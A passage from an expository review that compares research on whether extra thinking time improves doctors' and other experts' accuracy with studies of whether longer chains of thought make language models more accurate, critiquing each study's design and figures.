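Perhaps the extra time was too short to matter. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, tried to give people much more by randomly assigning 36 senior trainees in jaw and facial surgery either 15 or 30 minutes for ten cases. They found no reliable difference in errors. But the group with 30 minutes used only about 11 of them, or 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 seconds in the other group. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

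Another way to add time is to have people reconsider their first answers. In a separate experiment published in 2015, Monteiro and colleagues had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases quickly, then carefully reconsider each diagnosis before confirming or changing it. The residents spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second. They changed 60 of their 745 diagnoses (8%), and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 (41%) to 322 (43%).

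The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. The diagnoses they chose to change had scored an average of 0.64 out of 2, while those they kept had scored 1.25. Changing them raised their average to 0.90. But the residents changed only 28 of their 158 completely wrong diagnoses. Half of the residents could reread the full case, and the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate.

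Residents also gained a little from changing their answers in a real exam. *Blink or think* examined keystroke records from 500 residents who took an American certification exam in 2010. On average, they changed their answers to 9.6 of the 80 diagnosis questions. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong. Some changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, so the net gain was at most about three questions in 80. The benefit was larger on complex cases.

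In both of these studies, people decided for themselves which answers to reconsider and how hard to think. Structured reflection, in which doctors must write down the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, is much more demanding and has had better results.

### Taking time away

Doctors whose accuracy improves little with extra time might still be much less accurate when they have too little. ALQahtani's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents*, reports two experiments with senior internal medicine residents in Riyadh. In the first, which she and her colleagues published in 2016, she randomly assigned 44 residents to diagnose eight written cases with or without time pressure.

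The residents under pressure had to imagine a busy emergency room. After each case, they saw one bar for the work remaining and another for the time remaining, with messages such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". There was actually no deadline, and the screen showed them falling behind however fast they worked. The researchers left out one extremely slow resident from each group and gave half marks for partly correct diagnoses. The hurried residents earned 33% of the marks and the others earned 51%.

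A second experiment with 75 residents, published in 2018, found a smaller loss. The table compares both experiments with trials in which researchers tried to slow people down.

| Experiment | Faster group | Slower group | Accuracy, faster and slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 69 seconds per case | 89 seconds per case | 44.5% and 45.0% |
| Khan and colleagues | 52 seconds | 68 seconds | No reliable difference |
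| ALQahtani, first experiment | 96 seconds | 152 seconds | 33% and 51% |
| ALQahtani, second experiment | 86 seconds | 182 seconds | 44% and 53% |

The time spent on each case doesn't explain why only the residents in Riyadh did worse when hurried. In the first experiment, they spent longer on each case than even the careful group in the study by Norman and colleagues, although the cases were different and may have taken longer to read.

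ALQahtani suggests that the cases used by Norman and colleagues were so hard that more time could not help. In her own study, the loss of accuracy under time pressure was no longer statistically significant when she examined only the four hardest cases, and it almost vanished when she examined only the more experienced half of her residents. These results are weaker than they seem, because an analysis of half the cases or half the residents is less likely to detect a real effect, and the result for the hardest cases narrowly missed significance. To test her explanation, she would have needed to compare the loss on hard cases directly with the loss on easier ones.

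Another possibility is that the messages themselves caused the errors. Someone who reads seven times that they are falling behind may become anxious, and anxiety could cause errors even when there is plenty of time. In the second experiment, the hurried residents reported more stress (5.8 compared with 4.7 on a rating scale) and listed fewer plausible alternative diagnoses. ALQahtani concludes that both effects help explain the errors. But the significant links in her analysis ran from time pressure to stress and from time pressure to the number of alternatives. They don't show that either change made the residents less accurate.

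The second experiment also cut thinking time by more than the first, 96 seconds compared with 56, but reduced accuracy by half as much. If lost time were the only cause, we might expect the second experiment to have reduced accuracy more. Researchers could separate the effects of time and stress by showing every case for a fixed period. One group would get 90 seconds and no messages, another would get 180 seconds and false messages about being late, and a third would get 180 seconds and no messages.

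### Chess players and handball players

Deliberation seems to be more useful in chess. In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. The players did better when they had more time, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012). The article presents this as evidence against popular books that encourage people to trust their first impressions.

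A chess player can use extra time to produce new information. The player may imagine a move and the opponent's best reply, and discover that an attractive move loses a piece. The rules determine whether it does. A doctor reading a case can check whether each finding fits a diagnosis, but can't work out by thought alone that leukaemia sometimes causes knee pain. If this explanation is right, time should matter most in positions that reward calculation. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) provides some support for this. Weaker chess players had more trouble with tactics, where a few exact moves decide the outcome, than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

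Johnson and Raab reached a more favourable view of first impressions in *Take The First* (2003). They showed handball players scenes of attacking play and asked what a player could do next. About 60% of the players ended up choosing the first option they had thought of, and players tended to choose better when they had thought of only a few options. Their explanation is that experience brings good options to mind first, so a longer search mostly adds worse ones.

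The second finding has the same weakness as the correlation between slow diagnoses and errors. A player in an easy situation may see one obviously good pass, consider little else and choose it, while a player in a confusing situation may list many options and choose badly. Shorter lists would then be associated with better decisions even if searching for more options did no harm. To test whether it does harm, researchers would have to tell some players to stop after one or two options and others to continue.

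*When should I trust my gut?* (2012) found in two experiments that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among those who did not. One experiment was on basketball and the other on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. The researchers chose tasks that, unlike a chess combination, are hard to break into steps. On some tasks of this kind, thinking in words can even make people perform worse.

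### Accepting a weaker answer

Offering people time has little effect if they stop early, as the surgical trainees did with 19 minutes left. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, examined how people decide to stop. She gave 44 students puzzles where they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Half of them could also press a "don't know" button.

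Students grew more confident as they worked on a puzzle, but they were less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones. Among students who could have pressed "don't know", average confidence in the slowest quarter of answers was only 33%. Their confidence had also started at 33% on puzzles they answered fairly quickly, but they had kept working at that point, so they later accepted a level of confidence that they had not accepted at first.

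Ackerman named this explanation the Diminishing Criterion Model and published a fuller account of it in 2014. Suppose someone initially wants to be 80% sure of an answer before giving it, and lowers that standard by 10 points every 30 seconds. If an answer comes to mind at once with 85% confidence, they give it immediately. On a harder puzzle, they start with 30% confidence and gain 10 points every 30 seconds. After 75 seconds, their confidence and their standard are both at 55%, so they answer.

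If confidence matches accuracy, thinking has raised this person's chance of solving the harder puzzle from 30% to 55%. But a researcher who compares the two answers will find the slow answer to the harder puzzle less likely to be right than the fast answer to the easier one. So slow answers can be less accurate than fast ones even when every minute of thinking helps.

According to an older theory, people simply take slowness as a sign that they are probably wrong. Ackerman (2026) argues in *It's Time to Opt Out* that confidence would then track time very closely, but the usual correlation is only moderate. Both accounts could be partly right. Her ratings also measure how sure people felt, and people who take longer can feel less sure even on problems where time doesn't predict accuracy.

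People could avoid weak answers by admitting that they don't know, but they seldom do so often enough. In earlier work that Ackerman reviews, people declined to answer about 25% of the word puzzles and got only 55% of the rest right. On problems designed to suggest a wrong answer, they declined 7% and got about 35% of the rest right. In one well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Someone who feels sure of 10 cents has no reason to spend more time or press "don't know".

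In the 2026 paper, Ackerman reports three experiments with 596 people who could decline to answer. The confidence level at which they gave up stayed about the same however long they had been working, and did not depend on rewards or on whether the button was labelled "don't know", "skip" or "help". This suggests that people keep a fairly fixed standard for giving up on an answer, even though they relax their standard for a good enough answer as time passes.

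For a doctor, the equivalent of "don't know" is to order another test or ask a colleague. If Ackerman's model applies to diagnosis, a doctor could think about a case for a long time, learn nothing new, and then accept a diagnosis that had seemed too uncertain at first. Premature closure can therefore happen even after long deliberation. But lowering the standard for certainty is sometimes sensible. If further thought has stopped producing ideas and other patients are waiting, the doctor may do more good by moving on.

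### When more time helps

Further thinking can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that further thinking corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

Suppose further thinking corrects 20% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right answers wrong. A doctor who starts with 45% right gains 11 percentage points and loses 4.5, for a net gain of 6.5. A doctor who starts with 70% right gains 6 points and loses 7, for a net loss of 1. Further thinking therefore has to be more reliable to improve accuracy when the first answers are already good.

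The shares depend on what the person knows. Someone who has never learned about a disease will rarely correct a wrong diagnosis by thinking, so *c* is close to zero. An expert with a routine case has few mistakes to correct. ALQahtani proposes that time matters most between these extremes, for moderately experienced doctors working on cases that are neither obvious nor very hard. This fits her results and the lack of benefit on the harder cases that Norman and colleagues used, but she suggested it after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment that varies time, difficulty and experience together.

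Extra time also helps more when people can recognise a better answer. A chess player who finds a forced win can check it move by move, and anyone who tries 5 cents for the ball can confirm that the total is $1.10. Doctors have a harder task when two diseases fit most of the findings. Monteiro's residents mostly failed at an earlier step, since they never changed 130 of their 158 completely wrong diagnoses. Extra time is therefore more likely to help if something makes people doubt their wrong answers.

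Nearly all the medical experiments used written cases that contained every available finding. Extra time in a clinic can also let a doctor question the patient again or wait for a result, and these experiments don't measure that benefit. More time would have helped the runner's doctors only if they had used it to order a blood test.

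## Whether longer reasoning makes language models more accurate

Doctors gained little from spending more time on a written case. A language model might gain more, because each extra token adds computation and leaves a written result the model can use in the next step. But the extra text can also repeat a mistake or lead the model away from a correct answer.

### Gains from longer reasoning

The reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A proof like this has many steps that depend on one another, so a model could hardly produce one without writing out its reasoning. But one success can't show how much the length of the reasoning mattered. A better test is to run the same model on the same tasks at different effort settings.

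ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from such a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. In the standard version of the test, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other version, the software also kept the model's earlier reasoning.

| Effort setting | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning kept |
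|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard version, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. It also cut the run's cost from about $38,000 to $26,000, perhaps because the model needed fewer moves. Oddly, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Without a separate chain of thought, it may have written more of its working in the notes, which it could reread later.

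Effort made almost no difference when the software kept the earlier reasoning. Scores were close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, but the result also suggests that in the standard version, the model used some of its extra effort to recover conclusions it had reached and lost.

Gains usually shrink as reasoning gets longer. In *MMR-Life* (2026), a test of reasoning about several images at once, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of reasoning length, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 would add about as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. That pattern comes from comparing different models, and the ones that wrote more may have been better in other ways. With larger reasoning budgets, the same models improved at analogies but not at induction, which means inferring a general rule from examples.

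### Short and long answers to the same question

Models, like doctors, spend longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so comparing different questions can make longer reasoning look harmful even if it isn't. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They had four open reasoning models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 multiple-choice science questions 20 times. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems when only one answer to each problem counts.

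| Model | Shortest answer | Random answer | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest answers had a smaller advantage on the science questions. For the full version of DeepSeek-R1, they were slightly less accurate than randomly chosen ones. On the hardest third of the science questions, no model's right answers were shorter than its wrong ones. The models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third of the mathematics problems as on the easiest third. Hassid and colleagues conclude that hard questions still need long reasoning, but that a shorter attempt at a given question is more likely to be right.

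Comparing answers to one question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but nobody assigned the lengths. An attempt may be long because it started badly. Suppose a model picks one of two methods at random for a problem:

| Method | Tokens needed | Right if it finishes | Right if stopped at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Poor | 15,000 | 30% | 10% |

Right answers would average 7,500 tokens and wrong ones 13,750. But stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would lower accuracy from 60% to 50%, because some attempts that start badly reach the right answer with more reasoning.

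Hassid and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction, in models' chains of thought. On the mathematics problems, the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 used these words an average of 95 times in correct attempts and 352 times in wrong ones. In most comparisons, correct attempts contained fewer of them even when the wrong attempts were of similar length.

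Choosing short attempts can still be sensible even if their length is only a sign that they started well. Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts at once, stopping when the first three finish, and taking the majority answer from those three. For the same amount of computation, this was more accurate than voting over all the attempts, and it was up to 33% faster.

They also trained a model on 1,000 problems with ten solutions each, using either the shortest solution to each problem, the longest or one chosen at random. Average accuracy in mathematics was 57.9% after training on short solutions, 56.0% after long ones and 56.3% after random ones. This comes closer to testing whether length affects accuracy, but the trained models' reasoning differed in length by only about 8%, and the short solutions may have been better training examples for reasons other than length.

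A model's most accurate answers can be longer than its shortest ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small models on two sets of mathematics problems. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, the second- or fourth-shortest answers were the most accurate, and accuracy then declined with length. Some of that decline may have occurred because the researchers stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit would usually have counted as wrong.

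### Making a model reason for longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. One question mentioned an apple and an orange, included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer to such questions was always two. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant program code in place of the probabilities, it fell to about 80%. With longer reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the probability version and improved on the code version.

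Another version used questions that imitated famous puzzles. For example, models were told that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. They often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy in this version, apparently because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

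Longer reasoning also made Claude Opus 4 worse at predicting students' grades. The model relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues found some of their largest declines in accuracy in a separate test, where they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This test has the same weakness as the comparison by Hassid and colleagues, since the long answers may have started badly. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set its reasoning budget. On logic puzzles, accuracy also clearly declined when the models determined the length, but results were mixed when the researchers did.

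The experiments with set budgets show that extra reasoning can cause errors, but not that it usually does. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to make accuracy fall, and the models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests. All nine models date from 2025. Repeating the fruit questions on current models would show whether extra reasoning still makes them less accurate.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to reason for longer. Whenever a model was about to finish its chain of thought, they replaced the marker that ends it with "Wait". On school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 82.2% right with an average of 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

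Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their simplified account, answers lie on a line, and the model's answers form a bell curve centred a distance *d* from the best answer. The reward for an answer is also a bell curve, centred on the best answer. If *V* is the sum of the two curves' variances, the average reward is exp(−*d*²/(2*V*))/√(2π*V*), which is highest when *V* = *d*².

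Suppose the centre of the model's answers stays at a distance *d* = 2 from the best answer, and the reward curve has a variance of 1. Raising the variance of the answers from 0.25 to 3 raises the average reward from 0.072 to 0.121, because more answers land near the best one. Raising the variance further, to 25, brings the average reward back down to 0.072.

This account probably explains the decline better than the early gain. A mathematics answer gets no credit for being close, and random variation would seldom produce the right number, so a gain of 5 points suggests that some of the rechecking corrected real mistakes.

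Ghosal and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were, using entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. Entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew to about 6,100 tokens. But the model still got more than 70% of the problems right at that length, which would be unlikely if its numerical answers varied that much, so some of the increase may reflect different wording.

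### Several attempts and a vote

Ghosal and colleagues compared two ways of using a budget of 16,000 tokens. One long chain of thought lowered the small model's accuracy by about 12 points, while splitting the budget among independent attempts and taking the most common answer raised it by about 10.

Voting corrects scattered mistakes when the right answer is the most common one, but it makes the final answer wrong more often when most attempts share a misconception. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance and all the wrong attempts agree, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

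Separate attempts have another advantage over one long chain, because a mistake in one doesn't become part of the text the others build on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts that can be reliably evaluated or combined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that lengthening one chain, voting over finished attempts and searching among partial solutions fail in different ways, so the total number of tokens is not enough to predict accuracy.

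### Why accuracy might fall

Researchers have proposed several causes for the declines, and each predicts harm on different tasks.

| Proposed cause | Where longer reasoning should do most harm | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes accumulate over many steps | Long tasks where every step must be exact | A program that carries out the steps |
| Irrelevant details mislead the model | Questions with tempting but useless information | Removing that information |
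| The model abandons a right answer | Questions it usually gets right at first | Stopping earlier |

If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in 2% of its steps, it has an 82% chance of completing 10 steps without one, but only a 36% chance of completing 50. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the chance of a mistake also grows with each step. They tested twelve models on tasks that included puzzles that require rearranging a list through a sequence of exact moves. For GPT-4o, their formula for the chance of a mistake at step *d* is 0.02 + 0.001*d*, which implies an accuracy of about 77% on puzzles that need 10 moves and 34% on those that need 30.

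GPT-4o scored 78% and 34%. These scores match the formula's predictions but aren't independent evidence for it, because Guo and colleagues estimated its parameters from the same kind of accuracy figures. Puzzles with more moves are also harder, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning longer about the same puzzle makes models less accurate. Asking models to reason for longer changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, while letting them use a program to carry out the moves raised it from 17–42% to 76–94%.

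Accumulated mistakes don't easily explain the declines in the other experiments. Counting two fruits takes almost no steps, so there is little chance for mistakes to accumulate. Guo and colleagues also expect longer reasoning to help with most school arithmetic, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it eventually lowered accuracy on such problems. Misleading details better explain the decline on the fruit questions, but many of the school problems contained no irrelevant information.

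The remaining possible explanation is that models change right answers to wrong ones. As with people, further reasoning is more likely to lower accuracy when most first answers are right. This could explain why accuracy declines on very easy questions, including the fruit questions.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) offers some evidence that longer reasoning can make models less accurate. Models often reached the right answer partway through and ended with a wrong one, and they would have scored higher if someone had stopped each chain of thought at the first point where its answer was right. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because only someone who already knows the right answer can stop there. A model that went through all four options of a multiple-choice question in turn would score 100% by this method, even if it were only guessing. A fairer count would include the wrong answers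 that later reasoning corrected. In many chains of thought, the model also settles on its final answer well before the end, so the later text can't make that answer wrong.

### Everyday puzzles and other people's beliefs

In Tang's (2026) *BrainBench*, models answer 100 questions that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Both improved most on questions about what people mean in social situations, by 27 and 33 points. But GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase refers to.

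Tang suggests that reasoning sometimes led the models to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, but the losses involve too few answers to establish this. Each category had only five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs of each, the total of 300 answers per model implies three runs. With 15 answers per category, a loss of 27 percentage points is four answers. The overall gains of about 3 points are only nine or ten answers out of 300.

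Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Questions in the hardest set involved up to four levels of belief, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is. On this set, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made little difference on two sets with fewer levels of belief.

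A cap on output length may have caused some of this decline. Gong and colleagues limited most models to 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons past such a limit never gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens. When the researchers stopped a small Qwen model's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The gain may have come from the shorter reasoning itself or only from leaving the model room to answer.

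More reasoning also seems to help with some belief questions and hurt with others. On the questions with four levels, a larger Qwen model solved 58 both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Random variation between runs could explain some of these differences, since Gong and colleagues did not report comparing two runs in the same mode.

### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

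Models can also shorten their reasoning without being asked to. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems alone, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, paired with another problem, and after an unrelated exchange. In almost every case, the models wrote less when the problem did not appear alone.

| Model and test | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, with other text | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with other text |
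|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad mathematics, after Shakespeare | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad mathematics, after Shakespeare | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science questions, after Shakespeare | 10,762 | 3,711 | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, science questions, after an unrelated exchange | 12,927 | 3,334 | 89.6% | 88.7% |

The irrelevant text shortened Gemini's reasoning by 74% but hardly changed its accuracy, so much of its usual reasoning on those questions must have been unnecessary. The other models lost more accuracy, but shorter reasoning may not fully explain the loss, because the irrelevant text could also have directly made them worse at the problems.

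The models shortened their reasoning mostly by checking their answers less. When text from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem, the part of Qwen3-32B's chains of thought before the first possible answer was 12% shorter, and the part after it was 36% shorter. The model mentioned the plays only briefly, if at all, and dismissed them as irrelevant. In the fruit questions, by contrast, irrelevant details led to longer reasoning. A model can easily dismiss a play as unrelated to a mathematics problem, but a statement about probabilities looks as if it might matter.

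Rodionov and colleagues tested whether more checking would help by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to chains of thought that the models had written after text from Shakespeare's plays. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays left in and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them, still well short of the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone. The gains with the plays left in are only a few problems out of 400 and could be chance. Rechecking the same solution therefore appears to work better without the irrelevant text.

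### Confidence after longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can raise a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and confidence rises from 75% to 85%, the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 10, but it would grow to 20 if confidence rose to 95%.

The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) examined tasks with several right answers and found that longer chains of thought were associated with lower confidence and better calibration. As tasks became more complex, models with short chains found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed confident, while models with long chains became less confident. The link between length and confidence is a correlation, though, and a hard task could cause both long reasoning and low confidence.

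In Rodionov and colleagues' results, by contrast, longer reasoning went with higher confidence. They cut the end off Qwen3-32B's chains of thought and asked the model how confident it was in the nearly finished solution. When asked with no irrelevant text present, it gave the highest possible rating to 62.0% of the solutions it had written for problems alone, but to only 41.2% of the generally shorter ones it had written when Shakespeare's text preceded the problem. The researchers did not report how many solutions in each group were correct, so the difference in confidence could reflect either better or worse calibration.

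They also found that a model's confidence can change even if its reasoning stays the same. When they put 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before solutions originally written for problems presented alone, the share of solutions given the highest confidence rating rose from 62.0% to 90.4%. The solutions were identical, so the model had no good reason to be more confident in them. This may explain why the models checked their work less, since a model that rates its solution highly has less reason to continue.

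Models that express doubt in their reasoning are not necessarily well calibrated. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. Training models to reason made them correct themselves and admit uncertainty more often, but admitting uncertainty was often unrelated to accuracy or associated with wrong answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs of a right answer.

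A fair test also has to separate confidence before reasoning from confidence after it, as *CALIBER* does. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. If it succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, it should state 60% confidence. After each attempt, it should estimate how likely that answer is to be right, ideally giving high confidence to the 6 right answers and low confidence to the 4 wrong ones.

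Researchers could measure the effect of length directly by giving one model the same questions at every effort setting, with no irrelevant text, and recording its confidence before and after reasoning. If the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank at higher settings, they would still need to check whether the model had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or was only more accurate, with its confidence unchanged.

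## When a finding about people predicts a finding about language models

Psychologists have studied human errors for much longer than anyone has studied language models, so it would be useful if their findings transferred, meaning that they correctly predicted what researchers find in models. Some findings clearly don't transfer. For example, extra time did little to help doctors reading written cases, but a chain of thought often helps a model a great deal.

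### An argument from shared causes

It isn't enough that two errors look alike. A better argument for transfer goes through the cause of the error:

1. People make a certain error, and psychologists know its cause.
2. The cause lies in the task, in the material the reasoner learned from, or in the reasoner's own limits.
3. A language model shares that cause.
4. The model will therefore make the same error.

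The argument works well for the link between slow answers and errors. That link exists mainly because hard questions cause both, so it should hold for any person or system that spends more effort on them, as medical residents and reasoning models both do.

Few human errors have such a clear cause. Researchers still disagree about whether doctors settle on a diagnosis too early because of bias or because they lack knowledge, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for a model trained on a large medical literature.

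When a human limit causes an error in people, that is weak evidence that models will make the same error. Models don't tire, and they don't have to hold a case in working memory. Some people may overrate their answers to protect their self-esteem. Models are also more confident in answers that appear as their own, but this may have a cause other than pride. A model can still make an error that a human limit causes in people, but the human cause gives no reason to expect it.

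Training on human-written text is a stronger reason to expect human errors in a model, because a model trained to continue such text may reproduce the mistakes in it. But later training can remove them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on 150 new puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. The earliest models rarely did, because most of their answers made no sense. A late version of GPT-3 gave it 80% of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 15% and GPT-4 never. Even when told to answer as briefly as possible, GPT-4 got 88% right.

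Shared rewards are also a strong reason to expect a finding about people to hold for language models. For example, many exams reward students for guessing, and training rewards models for it too.

### Six tasks on which thinking harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether findings about people transfer to language models. They chose six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people did worse when they deliberated or put their thoughts into words. They gave versions of these tasks to models from 2024, with and without a chain of thought.

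| Task | What made people worse | Models compared | Effect of a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow hidden rules | Putting the rules into words | 8 | Accuracy fell in 7, by 2 to 23 points |
| Matching faces | Describing the face | 6 | Accuracy fell in all 6, by 2 to 14 points |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explaining the labels | 3 | Learning took 2.3 to 4.3 times as many rounds |
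| Spotting contradictions | First explaining how both statements could be true | 5 | From 8 points worse to 43 points better |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Thinking in words instead of imagining the movement | 5 | From 8 points worse to 2 points better, none reliable |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Deliberating over many features | 4 | From 2 points worse to 15 points better in 3 models; much worse in Llama 3.1 70B |

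In the letter-string task, each model received 15 strings generated by hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B lost 6 to 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no reliable change.

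The largest difference was between the reasoning model o1-preview, which scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, and GPT-4o, which scored 94.0% on them without a chain of thought. Other differences between the models could explain part of that gap, but reasoning probably accounts for most of it, because GPT-4o scored only 62.5% on a subset of the same size when it reasoned first.

In the face task, models saw one face and picked the same person from five pictures that all fitted the same verbal description. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at the task, lost 3 points from 97.8%. Two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing without a chain of thought, so their small losses are little evidence of its effect.

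The task with exceptions had ten vehicles in two classes. A description such as "drives on glaciers" suggested the right class for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. After each guess the model received the right answer, and all earlier answers stayed in its context. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to label all ten correctly without a chain of thought and 12.5 with one. It often got stuck at eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the descriptions alone. With a chain of thought, the average rose from 2.3 rounds to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

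### Why only three of the losses carried over

Liu and colleagues attribute the split to whether people and models share the cause. Language is poorly suited to describing the fine detail of a face or a complicated pattern of letters, and explaining things in words encourages people to look for simple, broad rules. A model that reasons in language could have the same problems.

"Mind Your Step (by Step)" attributes the harm that deliberation does to people on the other three tasks to causes that don't apply to models. The people who missed contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models learn from text that contains a lot of it. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose from about 52% to 94% on two of the three sets of contradictions. People judge water levels better when they imagine tilting the cup, but a model has no experience of movement to draw on, so it loses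 nothing by reasoning in words. In the apartment experiment, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each, while the models could consult every statement as they reasoned. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, mainly because it often failed to give an answer afterward.

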